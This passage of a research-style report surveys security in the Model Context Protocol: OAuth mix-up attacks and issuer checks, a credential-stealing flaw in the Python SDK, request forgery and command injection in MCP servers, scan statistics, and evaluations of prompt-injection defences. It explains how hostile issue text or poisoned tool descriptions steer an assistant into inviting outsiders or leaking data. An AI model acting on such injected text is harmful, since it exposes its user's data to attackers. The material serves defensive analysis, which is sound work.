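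MCP requires Proof Key for Code Exchange (PKCE), OAuth's standard protection against the use of stolen codes. The client creates a secret at the start, sends only a scrambled form of it, and reveals the secret when it exchanges the code, so someone who intercepts only the code can't use it. In a mix-up, though, the client sends the attacker both the code and the secret. The `resource` field doesn't help either if the attacker's server intercepts the request before the legitimate server receives it.

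The July 2026 version therefore added an issuer check. Before opening the browser, the client records the issuer, the address that identifies the authorization server it means to use. The honest authorization server includes its address in its reply, in a field called `iss`. If the two differ, even by a trailing slash, the client must not send the code anywhere. In the mix-up, the assistant expects the converter's issuer but receives the calendar's, so it stops. The client must also store its login credentials under the issuer that provided them, never use them with another, and register again if an MCP server changes its authorization server.

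This protection works only if the honest authorization server sends `iss`, which it "should" do but doesn't have to. If the server hasn't announced that it sends the field, the client proceeds without it. According to the current Model Context Protocol authorization page, a future version will probably require the field.

### The September 2026 flaw in the Python SDK

Three days after the July release, Zuplo's *MCP Python SDK 2.0.0* (2026) reported that this SDK was the only client in its comparison that checked the issuer. Zuplo's *MCP Python SDK 1.29.0* (2026) found no such check in the older release line. By the end of September, the SDK's maintainers had disclosed a flaw in both lines that let a malicious MCP server steal the credentials a client used with an honest service.

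The flaw was in an earlier step, when the client asks the MCP server where its authorization server is and fetches a description of that authorization server. The description includes the address for exchanging codes. According to The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026), the SDK didn't always check the information it received. A malicious server could name its own authorization server, or supply a description that paired the real service's name with the attacker's address. The client then sent the attacker its client secret, a kind of password for the application, along with the authorization code and the PKCE secret. A malicious server can also misuse the lookup step to make the client contact a company's internal systems, a flaw called server-side request forgery.

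Comparing `iss` with the recorded issuer can't fix this, because the attacker supplied the recorded value. The specification warns that the check "provides no protection if the expected issuer was obtained from an unvalidated source", so a client could pass Zuplo's test and still be vulnerable.

Cycode, the security firm that reported the flaw, demonstrated the whole exchange in a test and obtained a valid token with all the permissions the application had. The attack needed several things to be true:

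- The application used the SDK as a client, over HTTP, with one of four built-in OAuth components.
- It could connect to an MCP server that its owner didn't fully control.
- It held credentials for a real service.

The flaw didn't affect servers built with the SDK, local connections, or clients that attached their own tokens. It was rated 6.5 out of 10 where a person had to sign in, and that person would have seen the real login page. The rating was 7.5 for two of the components, which are for agents that log in as themselves with nobody present.

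The maintainers released fixes on 7 September, in versions 1.30.0 and 2.2.0. The flaw went back to 1.9.1 in the older line and 2.0.0 in the newer one. How much the update does depends on the component:

| Component | After the update |
| --- | --- |
| `OAuthClientProvider`, for sign-in by a person | The client refuses a description that names an unexpected issuer |
| `ClientCredentialsOAuthProvider` and `PrivateKeyJWTOAuthProvider`, for agents that log in as themselves | No protection until the developer also names the issuer with `issuer=` |
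| `RFC7523OAuthClientProvider`, a deprecated component in the 1.x line | No such option, so the developer has to switch to another component |

Developers also need to clear old client registrations once, because these aren't tied to an issuer. If the client may already have connected to a malicious server, its owner should replace the client secret and revoke its tokens, since a stolen secret works until somebody changes it.

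For sign-in by a person, the OAuth standard for these descriptions already required a client to check that the issuer named in the description matches the place it came from. MCP has required clients to follow that standard since March 2025, and Billieres had publicly described a fault of the same kind, including the missing check. Yet according to the release notes, version 2.0.0 of the MCP project's own SDK made the check only when the server published the newer kind of metadata, and omitted it for older servers.

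The components for unattended agents had a different problem. A malicious server can name an authorization server whose description is consistent, and the SDK cannot detect that the secret belongs elsewhere unless the developer uses a new option to specify where it belongs. Requiring that option immediately would have broken existing applications, so the maintainers added a warning and will require the option in version 3.0. In version 1.30.0, Python hides that warning by default, so some applications that have installed the fix are probably still vulnerable.

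### Permissions that grow

The scopes a client first requests depend heavily on the server. If the calendar server lists the needed scopes when it first refuses a request, the assistant should ask for those. If it lists none, under MCP the client should ask for every scope the server publishes as supported. A general-purpose client doesn't know what each scope is for, so it leaves the choice to the user and the authorization server. If the vendor has published scopes for everything from reading events to sharing whole calendars, the manager sees a long list and probably approves it.

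A thief who finds that token in a log can do everything on the list. Cancelling the token is also disruptive, because every job that relied on it stops at once. The security guide therefore recommends that a server publish a short list of low-risk scopes and ask for others only when an operation needs them. For example, an assistant might need a scope for creating events to book a meeting, and would ask for permission to delete events only when the manager first wanted a meeting removed. The server should name all of an operation's scopes together, because asking for them one by one would send the manager back to the browser each time.

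Under the November 2025 version of MCP, a server asking for another scope was supposed to repeat the scopes the client already had. Since July 2026, the client has combined the old and new lists, so the server doesn't need to keep track of earlier scopes. An authorization server may grant less than the client requests, but MCP describes no step for a client to give up a scope it no longer needs.

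Nearly all of this guidance is optional for developers, so the vendor decides how tight the limits are. Scopes also can't replace the server's own checks. For example, if a manager's token permits deleting events, the calendar server must separately stop the manager from deleting the chief executive's meetings. Scopes also do little against prompt injection, because creating a meeting that an attacker requests in an issue takes the same scope as creating one the manager wants.

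### Stolen handles and the stateless design

Attackers can also steal handles, which replaced sessions in July 2026 as the way a server keeps track of information between calls. Suppose the calendar server issues a handle for a half-finished booking. If the server checks only the handle, a stranger who learns or guesses it can read or change the booking.

MCP forbids servers to treat possession of a handle as proof of identity. It recommends, but doesn't require, that they store each handle with the ID of the user who created it, taking that ID from the verified token rather than from anything the client claims. A server that does this refuses anyone who presents another user's handle with their own token.

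*MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (Kale, 2026) argues that dropping sessions shifted responsibility for enforcement from the protocol to the companies and developers that deploy it. Kale says anyone who can read or insert a handle in a conversation can exploit it, so hostile text in a ticket could give an attacker the equivalent of a credential. Long-running tasks have the same weakness unless the server ties each one to a user.

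Sessions never established who was calling. Since March 2025, MCP has required clients to send a token with every HTTP request, even within a session, and servers to check it. GitLab's *CVE-2026-52869* (July 2026) describes a flaw in the Python SDK's HTTP servers, which matched requests to sessions by the session identifier alone. Anyone who knew an identifier could send messages in another user's session, whatever token they presented. The identifiers were random, so an attacker would have had to find one in a log or on the network. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3482* notes that servers running without sessions were unaffected.

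Kale's argument is stronger on who has to make the fix. The SDK's maintainers fixed the session flaw once, in version 1.27.2, by recording who had created each session, and every developer who updated got the fix. They can't easily do the same for handles, because a handle looks like any other tool argument. Each server's developer has to write the check for every tool that accepts a handle, and some will forget.

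Handles are also more exposed than session identifiers were. A session identifier was sent in a part of the HTTP request that the model had no need to see, but a handle is in the model's context, where an attacker can use hostile text to ask for it. In their Model Context Protocol release post, the maintainers wrote that handles work better than hidden session state because the model can see them and pass them between tools.

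So the duty has moved mostly from the SDK to individual developers, and the new version gives them more chances to make a mistake. Kale's headline applies only to servers that accept a handle without checking the user, which MCP forbids. But the check can't prevent misuse when hostile text gets the manager's assistant to use the manager's own handle, because the user and the handle match.

### Five versions of the authorization rules

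MCP's first version had no authorization rules, and each version since has added some (Dhamsania, 2026, *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*).

| Version | What it added | What it left open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 November 2024 | No authorization framework | Every developer decided alone |
| 26 March 2025 | OAuth for remote servers, with PKCE for all clients; clients could register themselves | No explicit audience rule; a server could also issue tokens |
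| 18 June 2025 | Separate roles for MCP servers and authorization servers; the `resource` field and audience check; a ban on forwarding tokens; consent for each client in proxies | Clients had no `iss` check against mix-ups |
| 25 November 2025 | Web addresses as client IDs; requests for extra scopes when needed; refusal to proceed without PKCE support | Servers could still rely on self-registration |
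| 28 July 2026 | The `iss` check; credentials tied to their issuer; self-registration deprecated | Authorization servers needn't send `iss` |

The June 2025 version made the largest change to the design. In the March version's main example, the MCP server was also the authorization server, so the developer of a small calendar tool might have had to build a login system too. According to Parecki (2025), an OAuth specialist, the June change meant that MCP servers no longer had to issue tokens or sign users in, because a dedicated authorization server would do both. The June version also gave clients a standard way to find that server, but the Python SDK later failed to check this lookup properly.

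Authorization has been optional in every version of MCP, so the mandatory authorization rules apply only if a developer chooses to support it. The rules on audiences, issuers and scopes also don't cover local servers, such as the one that first held the tracker's API key.

Several rules also depend on the authorization server, which the MCP developer may not control. A client must refuse to continue if the authorization server doesn't advertise PKCE, and an MCP server must reject a token if it can't confirm that the token was issued for it. But a client may continue without `iss`, presumably because too many authorization servers don't send it yet. Companies that want one identity provider to approve connections for all their staff need a separate, optional extension.

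A new version of the MCP specification doesn't change servers that are already running. Dhamsania warns that any server built in MCP's first year probably relies on assumptions the specification has since dropped. Self-registration, which the confused-deputy attack on proxies depends on, will remain part of MCP until at least July 2027, because the project now waits at least twelve months before removing a deprecated feature (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

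## What flaws are found in MCP software, and how common are they?

Most of the flaws that surveys find in MCP servers would exist without a language model. PortSwigger's *MCP server vulnerabilities* describes an MCP server as a web API that answers any program able to send it a request. It can therefore have the same flaws as any other API. For example, a server can hide a tool from callers with narrow permissions but still run it for anyone who knows its name. An attacker can exploit such a flaw by sending requests directly to the server, without having to mislead an AI assistant.

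*Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) separates two problems. A tool's description can steer a model, which has no equivalent in older software, and the code behind the tool has the same kinds of faults as other code. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) also lists them separately, as failures to tell input from instructions and failures to validate input. Developers can patch ordinary code flaws and then test the fixes, which they can't do with prompt injection.

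Prompt injection can let an attacker exploit an ordinary software flaw, because the model writes the arguments that a server receives. Syed (2026), in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*, argues that servers must therefore treat every argument as untrusted, even one from a user's own assistant. Syed, an independent researcher, wrote this as an individual draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, so it isn't a standard.

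### Command injection and hostile links

Suppose the tracker server has a tool that exports issues to a file. The tool builds a command for the operating system's shell and includes the file name the model supplied. Shells treat certain characters as the end of one command and the start of another, so part of a carefully chosen file name can run as a command with the server's privileges. This is called command injection, and the same mistake in a database query is called SQL injection. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, found SQL injection in a document-search server whose maintainer has since released a patch.

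Clients can have this flaw too. When the assistant connects to a remote server, that server supplies the address of the sign-in page to open. The security company 8kSec describes CVE-2025-6514, a flaw in mcp-remote, a widely used connector for remote servers. A malicious server could supply a crafted sign-in address that ran commands on the user's computer.

A sign-in address can also contain a script. If the assistant opens the address without checking it, the script may run inside the assistant with the same access, possibly including the ability to start local programs. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* requires clients to accept only web addresses for sign-in and not to open them through a shell.

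### Request forgery

In server-side request forgery, an attacker gets a server to fetch an address it should not. Suppose the remote tracker server has a tool that fetches pages linked from issues. The server runs inside the vendor's network, so it may reach internal systems that a customer can't. If it runs on a rented cloud machine, it may also reach the metadata service, which can supply the machine's credentials. A customer could put one of these internal addresses in an issue and wait for an assistant to call the tool on it.

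Blocking the best-known dangerous addresses isn't enough. A permitted page can redirect the server to a forbidden one, and a host name can point to a harmless address when the server checks it and to an internal one when it connects. Syed recommends checking the actual network address at the moment of connection, checking again after every redirect, and separately limiting where the server's machine can connect.

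Proving that a server has this flaw can be hard without stealing data. Padilla tested a document server's tool, which took 11.9 seconds to respond when given the metadata service's address and 0.3 seconds when given an unreachable one. He took the delay as confirmation that the server could reach the service, but the request may have timed out. The maintainer has since limited the tool to approved sites.

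Using web addresses as client IDs also creates an opening for request forgery, because an unknown client can choose an address for the authorization server to fetch. The project's guidance on request forgery covers this risk and the lookups that clients make during sign-in, but the best-documented recent cases were in servers' own tools.

### The flaw that Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed

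In *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (October 2026), Stanciuc reported that Google, JPMorgan, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate (DINUM) and the Indonesian city of Tangerang had fixed request forgery flaws in their MCP servers. Syed had reported all five flaws.

CVE-2026-14540 affected versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0 of Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases and was rated 8.0 out of 10 for severity. The toolbox didn't check the network addresses it connected to or restrict redirects, so a crafted argument could send its requests elsewhere. Google added lists of allowed and blocked addresses, and protection against host names that change the address they point to.

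JPMorgan's server had two tools that fetched documents. According to Syed, one checked the site against an approved list, but the other fetched any address the caller supplied. Somebody on the team evidently knew about the risk but missed the second tool. The bank had adapted the server from an Amazon project that never fetched addresses supplied by callers, so it presumably introduced the flaw when it added that feature.

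In May, Syed had predicted that if the problem was structural, teams that shared no code or owner would all produce it. The five cases fit that prediction, but they don't show how common the flaw is, because Syed was looking for it and measuring its frequency would also require counting the servers without it. In a published update to Stanciuc's readers, Syed also said that five US federal MCP servers still had unresolved findings, including one for veterans' benefit claims.

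The MCP project's own example servers may have spread the problem. Syed's draft cites public reports of request forgery in the example server that fetches web pages. The project's *Security Policy* describes these examples as educational and not ready for production, and the project doesn't accept vulnerability reports for them.

### Start-up commands for local servers

An MCP client starts a local server by running a command from its configuration file. The server normally has the same access to the laptop as the client. Anyone who can change the command can make the client run any program, even one that isn't an MCP server. In April 2026, the security firm OX Security argued that this was a flaw in MCP's design.

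OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* describes several ways an attacker can supply the command used to start an MCP server. Some AI products let people add a server through a web form, in some cases without logging in, so a stranger could enter a command and the company's machine would run it. In the code editor Windsurf, hostile text on a website could make the assistant rewrite its own configuration, and the editor ran the new command without asking the user. According to ARMO, another security company, the official SDKs pass the command to the operating system without checking that it starts an MCP server. If the command does something else, the SDK returns an error, but only after the command has run.

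OX ran commands on six live platforms and listed ten affected products, three of which had patches at the time. It wanted the SDKs to run only approved commands, or only programs declared in advance, because one change there would protect every product built on them. Wondrasek's *How the OX Security Audit Exposed 7000 Plus MCP Servers* adds that OX cited the US cybersecurity agency's "secure by design" principles to argue that Anthropic was responsible as the protocol's owner.

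Anthropic declined to change the protocol. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* reports that Anthropic's only on-record word was "expected". According to OX, Anthropic explained that local start-up is a secure default and that developers must check the input. On the Model Context Protocol project's page about security reports, the maintainers say that a malicious local server can already run any code because the user has started it, and that a malicious client already controls the servers it starts. They add that the SDK's local connection "is not a sandbox" and that anyone who wants to isolate a server has to do so separately.

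The maintainers are right about the ordinary case, because running a command that the release manager wrote gives nobody any new power. The danger comes from applications that let somebody else write the command, and those would be unsafe with any protocol. But so many separate products make this mistake that the SDK probably makes it too easy. OX's proposed fix would reduce the problem but not eliminate it. One of the ten products, Upsonic, already had a list of approved commands, and OX got around it through the arguments to a permitted program.

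OX's announcement gives a figure of "up to 200,000 vulnerable instances" but doesn't explain how OX reached it, so the figure deserves less weight than the argument. OX also cites 7,000 publicly accessible servers, but public access alone doesn't make a server vulnerable to this attack. The weakness is in applications that start local servers from commands they shouldn't trust.

MCP has stricter rules for clients that install a local server with one click. Before running the command, the client must show it in full, warn that it will run code on the user's system, and get the user's approval. MCP also recommends, but does not require, running the server in a sandbox, which limits the files and networks the server can reach. If a local server accepts network connections, a malicious web page in the user's browser may also be able to reach it.

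### Exposed, vulnerable and exploited servers

A server is exposed if strangers can reach it and get a response, vulnerable if it has a flaw that an attacker could use, and exploited if somebody has used such a flaw. A server on the manager's laptop can be vulnerable without being exposed to the internet, while a public weather server may be exposed on purpose and have no flaws.

*MCP Servers on the Internet*, by the internet-scanning firm Censys, counts exposed MCP servers. Censys began looking for them on 24 April 2026 and had found 12,520 services at 8,758 network addresses by 28 April, and more than 21,000 services by 6 May. Much of that rise was probably the new scan finding servers that were already there. SiliconANGLE's *Model Context Protocol security risks grow as unsecured servers appear* (2025) reported in December that the security firm Bitsight had found roughly 1,000 servers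 without authorization. The two firms used different scans, so comparing their counts doesn't give a growth rate either.

Censys asked each server what it offered but never called a tool. It classed 687 services as offering control of a computer system, based on their tools' names, and about 90 had tools with names such as `run_command`. Censys doesn't know how many of those tools work. Some services may be test versions, and others may list their tools to anyone but require a credential to run them. One server that appeared to offer a company's database settings and API keys was most likely a decoy for attackers.

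Padilla tested live servers in July 2026. In four rounds over ten days, he confirmed 640 servers and tested 414 of them, finding 68 flaws that he verified by hand. He left out servers that rejected his first probes, so the 414 were probably less protected than public servers in general. He reported that 91.8% of the tested servers lacked OAuth, but a server without OAuth can still require an API key or a fixed token. In the one round for which he published the figure, 106 of 464 servers, or 23%, let anyone call their tools without a credential. Within three days, 193 of those 464 servers had disappeared, so counts like these soon go out of date.

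There is far less evidence about exploitation. *Someone Is Scanning for Your MCP Servers and AI Assistant Credentials* (Santander Pelaez, 2026) examined 14 days of logs from one small web host and found strangers searching for both. These searches show that attackers are interested, but don't show that any of them broke in. Neither the internet scans nor the source code scans measure how many servers attackers have broken into.

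### What scans of source code find

Source code scans can cover far more servers than live tests, including local ones. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) scanned listings from six registries. Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All* used AI to search code repositories. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) searched the code of servers in the official registry for 31 suspicious patterns. Huang and colleagues summarise an earlier study by Hasan and colleagues.

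| Scan | What it covered | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hasan and colleagues, 2025 | 1,899 open-source servers | 7.2% with general flaws; 5.5% with tool poisoning |
| Li and Gao, October 2025 | 67,057 servers | 833 vulnerable (1.2%); 18 with suspicious descriptions |
| Trend Micro | More than 19,000 repositories | An estimated 600–1,650 exploitable (3.1–8.6%) |
| Kraishan, August 2026 | 14,353 of the registry's 21,643 servers | 11.1% with a serious warning; about 7.6% after correction |

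These percentages differ partly because the scanners make different mistakes. At Trend Micro, only 4.1% of the flaws that the AI identified were exploitable. Kraishan manually checked 42 of his scanner's warnings in each of seven categories, then reduced each category's total by the share that were false.

| Flaw | Servers flagged | After correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open to unauthenticated connections | 9.57% | 6.83% |
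| Software components with no fixed version | 2.96% | 2.75% |
| Fetching unchecked addresses | 1.33% | 0.95% |
| Command injection | 1.06% | 0.18% |
| Overly broad permissions | 0.88% | 0.21% |
| Insecure handling of secrets | 0.69% | 0.26% |
| Forwarding a caller's token | 0.68% | 0.54% |

Most of the 7.6% comes from the first row, which covers settings such as accepting connections from any machine or turning authentication off. How dangerous these settings are depends on where the server runs, because a company firewall may keep outsiders from reaching it.

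The corrected figures could also be too low. Kraishan read 120 files in which his scanner had found nothing, and two of them forwarded a caller's token. Two cases are too few for a firm estimate. But he scanned about 19 files per repository, so if the scanner misses something in one or two files out of a hundred, token forwarding is much more common than 0.54%.

The scans' results differ most on tool poisoning. Kraishan found none in 14,353 servers and Li and Gao found 18 suspicious descriptions in 67,057, but Hasan and colleagues reported a rate of 5.5%. Kraishan's patterns would miss disguised instructions, but obvious poisoning seems to be rare in published servers. Successful attacks in laboratory tests show what a poisoned description can do once somebody installs it, but they don't measure how often people encounter one.

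### What registries check before listing a server

Clients use a registry to find a server's package or remote address. Anyone can publish a server in the official registry. According to Kraishan, the MCP ecosystem largely lacks the protections that older software registries developed over a decade, including signed packages, proof of a package's origin and automated malware checks. Li and Gao found that weak vetting and ownership checks also let attackers take over existing listings. When OX Security submitted a malicious test entry to 11 MCP registries, nine accepted it.

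An attacker can also compromise a server that people already trust. In older software ecosystems, attackers have taken over a maintainer's account and released a malicious update under the familiar name. A client that always downloads the newest version would run such an update the next time it starts, with the user's access to files and credentials.

The official registry would give users little warning of a change in what a tool does or how it is described, because it keeps no record of tool definitions. Kraishan found that 370 of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version had moved their remote address to a different host under the same name. Most of these moves were surely routine, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a change of hosting company from a takeover. He also found that 40.6% of these servers changed "silently", which is less alarming than it sounds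 because rewritten descriptions account for most of that figure.

Popularity doesn't help much in choosing a server. When Kraishan sorted servers into ten groups by GitHub stars, the most popular group had the lowest rate of serious warnings (7.5%) and the second least popular had the highest (18.6%), with no steady trend between them. He recommends that the registry start recording tool definitions, and that clients save each server's host and exact package at installation and alert the user if either changes.

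## Which defences limit the harm from injected instructions, and how well do they work?

Because developers can't patch prompt injection, most defences try to limit what an injected instruction can do. A defence can act before anyone installs a server, when the server lists its tools, when the assistant calls a tool, or from outside the programs while they run. What it can check depends on where it acts. A scanner can check the converter's description but not an issue that a customer will file next month. A network filter can check where data is going, but it can't tell whether the manager wanted to send it.

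Most tests of these defences use a fixed list of attacks rather than adaptive attacks, which an attacker keeps changing until one gets through. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Nasr and colleagues of twelve defences that work on the model or its text, such as classifiers that look for suspicious wording. Earlier reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the twelve, but adaptive attacks beat most of them more than 90% of the time.

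*CounterSteer* (2026) describes a newer defence that has worked better so far. It adjusts a model's internal activity to weaken the effect of injected instructions. On the AgentDojo benchmark, which covers banking, travel, messaging and office tasks, it cut attack success from 47.5% to 7.9%, and the agent kept 94.4% of its normal performance when nobody was attacking. In a separate adaptive test, the attacker could try 24 wordings per case against the live defence and succeeded in 3 of 18 cases. The method needs access to the model's internals, so a company that uses a model through an API can't add it, but can still control what happens outside the model.

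### Scanning and review before installation

A scanner that reads tool descriptions can catch crude poisoning, such as an instruction to open a configuration file, but it also raises false alarms. In the tests in *VIPER-MCP* (2026), Cisco's scanner labelled powerful but legitimate tools unsafe because it checked their descriptions rather than their code. Another scanner, MCPSafetyScanner, often flagged ordinary file access as evidence of compromise. The paper's own tool, VIPER-MCP, traces how untrusted input moves through a server's code, then runs the server to confirm each suspected flaw. It raised no false alarms on harmless servers, but it looks for coding flaws rather than poisoned descriptions, and it doesn't yet cover SQL injection.

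Some scanners remove any tool whose description mentions another tool. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Think Twice Before You Act* that a description can influence the choice of another tool without naming it, and that many such mentions are legitimate. For example, a payment tool's description may need to include an instruction to verify the user's identity first.

A malicious server can have a harmless-looking description. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) mentions an unofficial server for the email service Postmark that silently copied every email to attackers. A listing in the official registry doesn't prove that a server is safe either, because a publisher only has to prove control of a code repository or a domain.

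In *ToolGuardian*, Ravindran and Deochake (2026) tested how much more evidence a reviewer needs. ToolGuardian collects facts about a tool from up to four sources: its documentation, the system calls it makes, trial runs with fake services, and its source code. It then applies rules written in Answer Set Programming, a logic language in which a solver works out what follows from a set of facts. For example, one rule denies any tool that can both run shell commands and reach the network. The same facts always lead to the same decision, which an administrator can trace to a rule.

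The test used eight harmless open-source tools and eight malicious variants with unchanged descriptions. Each row of the table adds a source of evidence to those above it.

| Evidence added | Malicious tools rejected | Harmless tools rejected | Harmless tools restricted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Documentation | 5 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| System calls | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Trial runs | 6 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
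| Source code | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

With documentation alone, ToolGuardian did no better than chance. Trial runs gave the best balance, with an F1 score (which combines missed and mistaken rejections) of 0.86. When ToolGuardian also read the source code, it caught one more malicious tool but rejected harmless ones, including a terminal controller that needs to run programs. It never admitted a harmless tool without restrictions, so someone would have had to manage limits on every harmless tool it let in.

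Sixteen tools are too few to estimate an error rate reliably, and the test included no attacker who adapted to the rules. An attacker who expected trial runs could write a server that behaves well until it receives a particular input.

### Signed and pinned descriptions

A client can guard against a rug pull by pinning a tool's description, which means storing a fingerprint of the approved version and alerting the user to any change. Many honest developers also rewrite their descriptions, so most alerts would be for harmless changes, and the manager might soon stop reading them. Pinning doesn't help if the description was already hostile when the manager approved it.

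A digital signature lets the client check who wrote a text and whether anyone altered it on the way, but not whether the text is safe. The converter's author can register a domain, obtain a certificate and sign a description that contains an instruction to copy open issues into an argument. The signature will be valid, and the description will still contain the hostile instruction. Signatures do protect the manager from an impostor who copies a trusted server's name, or from someone who changes its messages in transit.

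AttestMCP, an extension that Maloyan and Namiot designed in response to their own attack tests, would add this kind of proof to MCP. It has four main parts:

- A certificate names the server and the kinds of MCP feature it may use, such as tools or sampling. Vendors such as Anthropic and Cursor would issue certificates for their own products and recognise one another's. A commercial server's owner would prove control of a domain, and an open-source author would prove control of a package account and confirm their identity.
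- Every message carries a code computed from its content and a secret key, along with the time and a random number. The client rejects a message if somebody has altered it, if the random number has appeared before, or if the message is more than 30 seconds old.
- Requests that use the sampling feature carry a label with the server's identity, so the client can distinguish them from the user's own words.
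- The user must approve any flow of information from one server to another.

A client can accept unsigned servers with a warning, ask the user about each one, or refuse them all. Once a server has shown a certificate, the client treats a missing one as suspicious. The paper's example certificate doesn't cover the wording of any description, so the converter's author could change the description after approval and still send it with a valid code. A client would therefore need pinning as well.

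Maloyan and Namiot repeated their 847 attack scenarios with AttestMCP added to the client.

| Attack | MCP alone | With AttestMCP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hostile text in retrieved content | 47.8% | 18.4% |
| Manipulated tool response | 52.1% | 14.2% |
| Spread from one server to another | 61.3% | 8.7% |
| Injection through sampling | 67.2% | 11.3% |
| Overall | 52.8% | 12.4% |

The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds per message at first and 2.4 milliseconds after the client had stored the result of the certificate check. A model usually takes between half a second and two seconds to respond, so a user wouldn't notice the delay.

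The 8.7% in the third row is probably too low. Elsewhere, the paper gives that figure for strict isolation, in which no information passes between servers. The agent then completes only 61.8% of its tasks. With the approval prompts that AttestMCP uses by default, 31.7% of those attacks succeeded and the agent completed 87.4% of its tasks, compared with 94.2% without the defence. If so, the overall figure of 12.4% would also be too low.

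The first row is also puzzling because the tracker's honest server would attach a valid code to a customer's hostile issue, so it isn't clear why signing should cut these attacks by more than half. The paper doesn't separate the effects of the four parts. Maloyan and Namiot acknowledge that they didn't try to get around AttestMCP and that they assumed users read every prompt carefully.

### Keeping descriptions apart

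A client can keep a tool's description from influencing decisions about other tools, without having to judge whether the description is trustworthy. Shi and colleagues' defence, Tool-Guard (unrelated to ToolGuardian), takes this approach. Before the agent runs a call, Tool-Guard checks whether the call fits the user's request and whether its arguments come from that request or from earlier results. If either check fails, it moves the tool into a separate group and has the model plan again with each group's descriptions separately.

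Suppose the converter's description has led the model to add a stranger to Friday's meeting. The stranger's address appears in neither the manager's request nor the tracker's results, so `create_event` moves to the separate group. The model then plans the meeting without reading the converter's description, and the manager can still use both tools.

Shi and colleagues tested Tool-Guard on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. They poisoned about 40% of the tools, choosing ones that agents seldom use, and aimed the attacks at sensitive tools, such as one for sending money. Attacks often succeeded against five existing defences, including a filter that removes irrelevant tools and an instruction in the system prompt to ignore injected instructions. Tool-Guard reduced attack success to a level they describe as negligible, but used about 1.5 times as many tokens. It also worked against adaptive variants of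 the attack and had little effect on ordinary tasks.

It may do less against hostile issues. If a customer puts the stranger's address in an issue, the address comes from an earlier result and so passes the second check. The attack then fails only if the first check detects that the manager never asked for this guest.

### Policy checks on each call

The assistant may call `create_event` to invite the people assigned to Friday's issues, as the manager asked. It may also make the call because a hostile issue has led it to invite an outsider and paste details of an unfixed security bug into the invitation. The calendar server accepts both calls because the assistant sends the same valid token each time. The token proves that the manager allowed the assistant to use the calendar, but not that the manager wanted a particular meeting.

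A policy check compares the call with what the job requires. For example, a rule might limit meeting guests to the company's own domain, and ordinary software can enforce it no matter how persuasive the issue was. But the rule has to exist before the attack, and it can't stop a harmful call that stays within its limits. The guest rule wouldn't block a 3 a.m. meeting with a colleague, even if the hostile issue had asked for it.

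The best-tested system of this kind is Progent, which checks each call against rules about tools and their arguments. Its developers reported that it cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. Narisetty and colleagues independently repeated the test with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, averaging three runs. Attack success fell from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written to get around Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time. That attack probably wasn't very strong, since it did worse than the standard ones. The researchers used a single template, didn't try automated optimisation, and call the result one small data point.

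Progent was also one of the five defences that Shi and colleagues found inadequate against poisoned descriptions. The two results are compatible because software enforces Progent's rules but a language model writes them, and Shi and colleagues added text to their descriptions to mislead that model. Having a person write and approve the rules would remove this weakness but require more work for each new kind of task.

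CaMeL, another system that Narisetty and colleagues review, instead labels each value with its source and permitted readers and checks the labels before a call. For example, it could mark the text of a security bug as readable only by staff, then block an invitation that would send it to anyone else. In its developers' tests, no attack of the types they considered succeeded. The agent completed 77% of its tasks under attack, compared with 84% without CaMeL, and used nearly three times as many tokens. Developers have to rebuild an agent to use CaMeL, whereas Progent can run as a proxy in front of an existing one.

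ToolGuardian's second stage checks tool calls while an agent works. It uses facts about the tools, the agent's earlier calls and a profile of the task, which states, for instance, whether the task permits network access or changes to data. In one of the paper's examples, an agent reads records from a database and then updates a project on GitHub. Both tools are harmless and each call is acceptable alone, but ToolGuardian blocks the update because it could send private records to GitHub. The same kind of rule could stop the assistant from inviting an outsider after reading a security bug.

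Ravindran and Deochake tested this stage on 20 scenarios, 12 with a single call and 8 with a sequence of calls, and ToolGuardian decided all of them correctly. They designed the scenarios and the rules together, so the score mostly confirms that the rules work as intended. A more informative test used a version written in ordinary code, without the rules about combinations of calls. That version still judged all 12 single-call scenarios correctly but allowed four dangerous sequences. When a language model made the decisions instead, it got all 20 scenarios right with detailed rules. Without them it got 15 right, blocking four harmless scenarios and allowing one harmful one. Ravindran and Deochake describe the solver's delay as negligible but give no figure for it. They did not test this stage against an attacker who adapts to it, either.

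Secure MCP (SMCP) is the most ambitious design and has the least evidence behind it. *SMCP* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a trusted registry that gives every user, agent, server and data source a 32-character identity code and a digital credential. The agent and the server authenticate each other before they exchange anything. Each call carries a "security context", which includes the chain of people and agents behind the request, a risk level and the sensitivity of the data. A policy engine can permit the call, deny it, or permit it with conditions such as masking personal details or limiting the number of rows. Every decision goes into a signed log.

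The log would show that the manager had delegated the task to the assistant and which tool the assistant had called. The policy engine could refuse outside guests whenever the task involved confidential data. But none of the ten fields in the security context records whether the model has read text from an outsider, and the identities and credentials are the same whether the manager or a hostile issue causes the call. Hou and colleagues say SMCP reduces the risk of prompt injection because policy checks would prevent hostile text from gaining extra privileges. The customer's attack doesn't need extra privileges, since the assistant already has permission to create the event.

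The paper illustrates SMCP with a sales query and gives no measurements of attack success, false refusals or delay. SMCP also ties its security context to a session. MCP no longer has sessions, so developers would have to attach and verify the context some other way.

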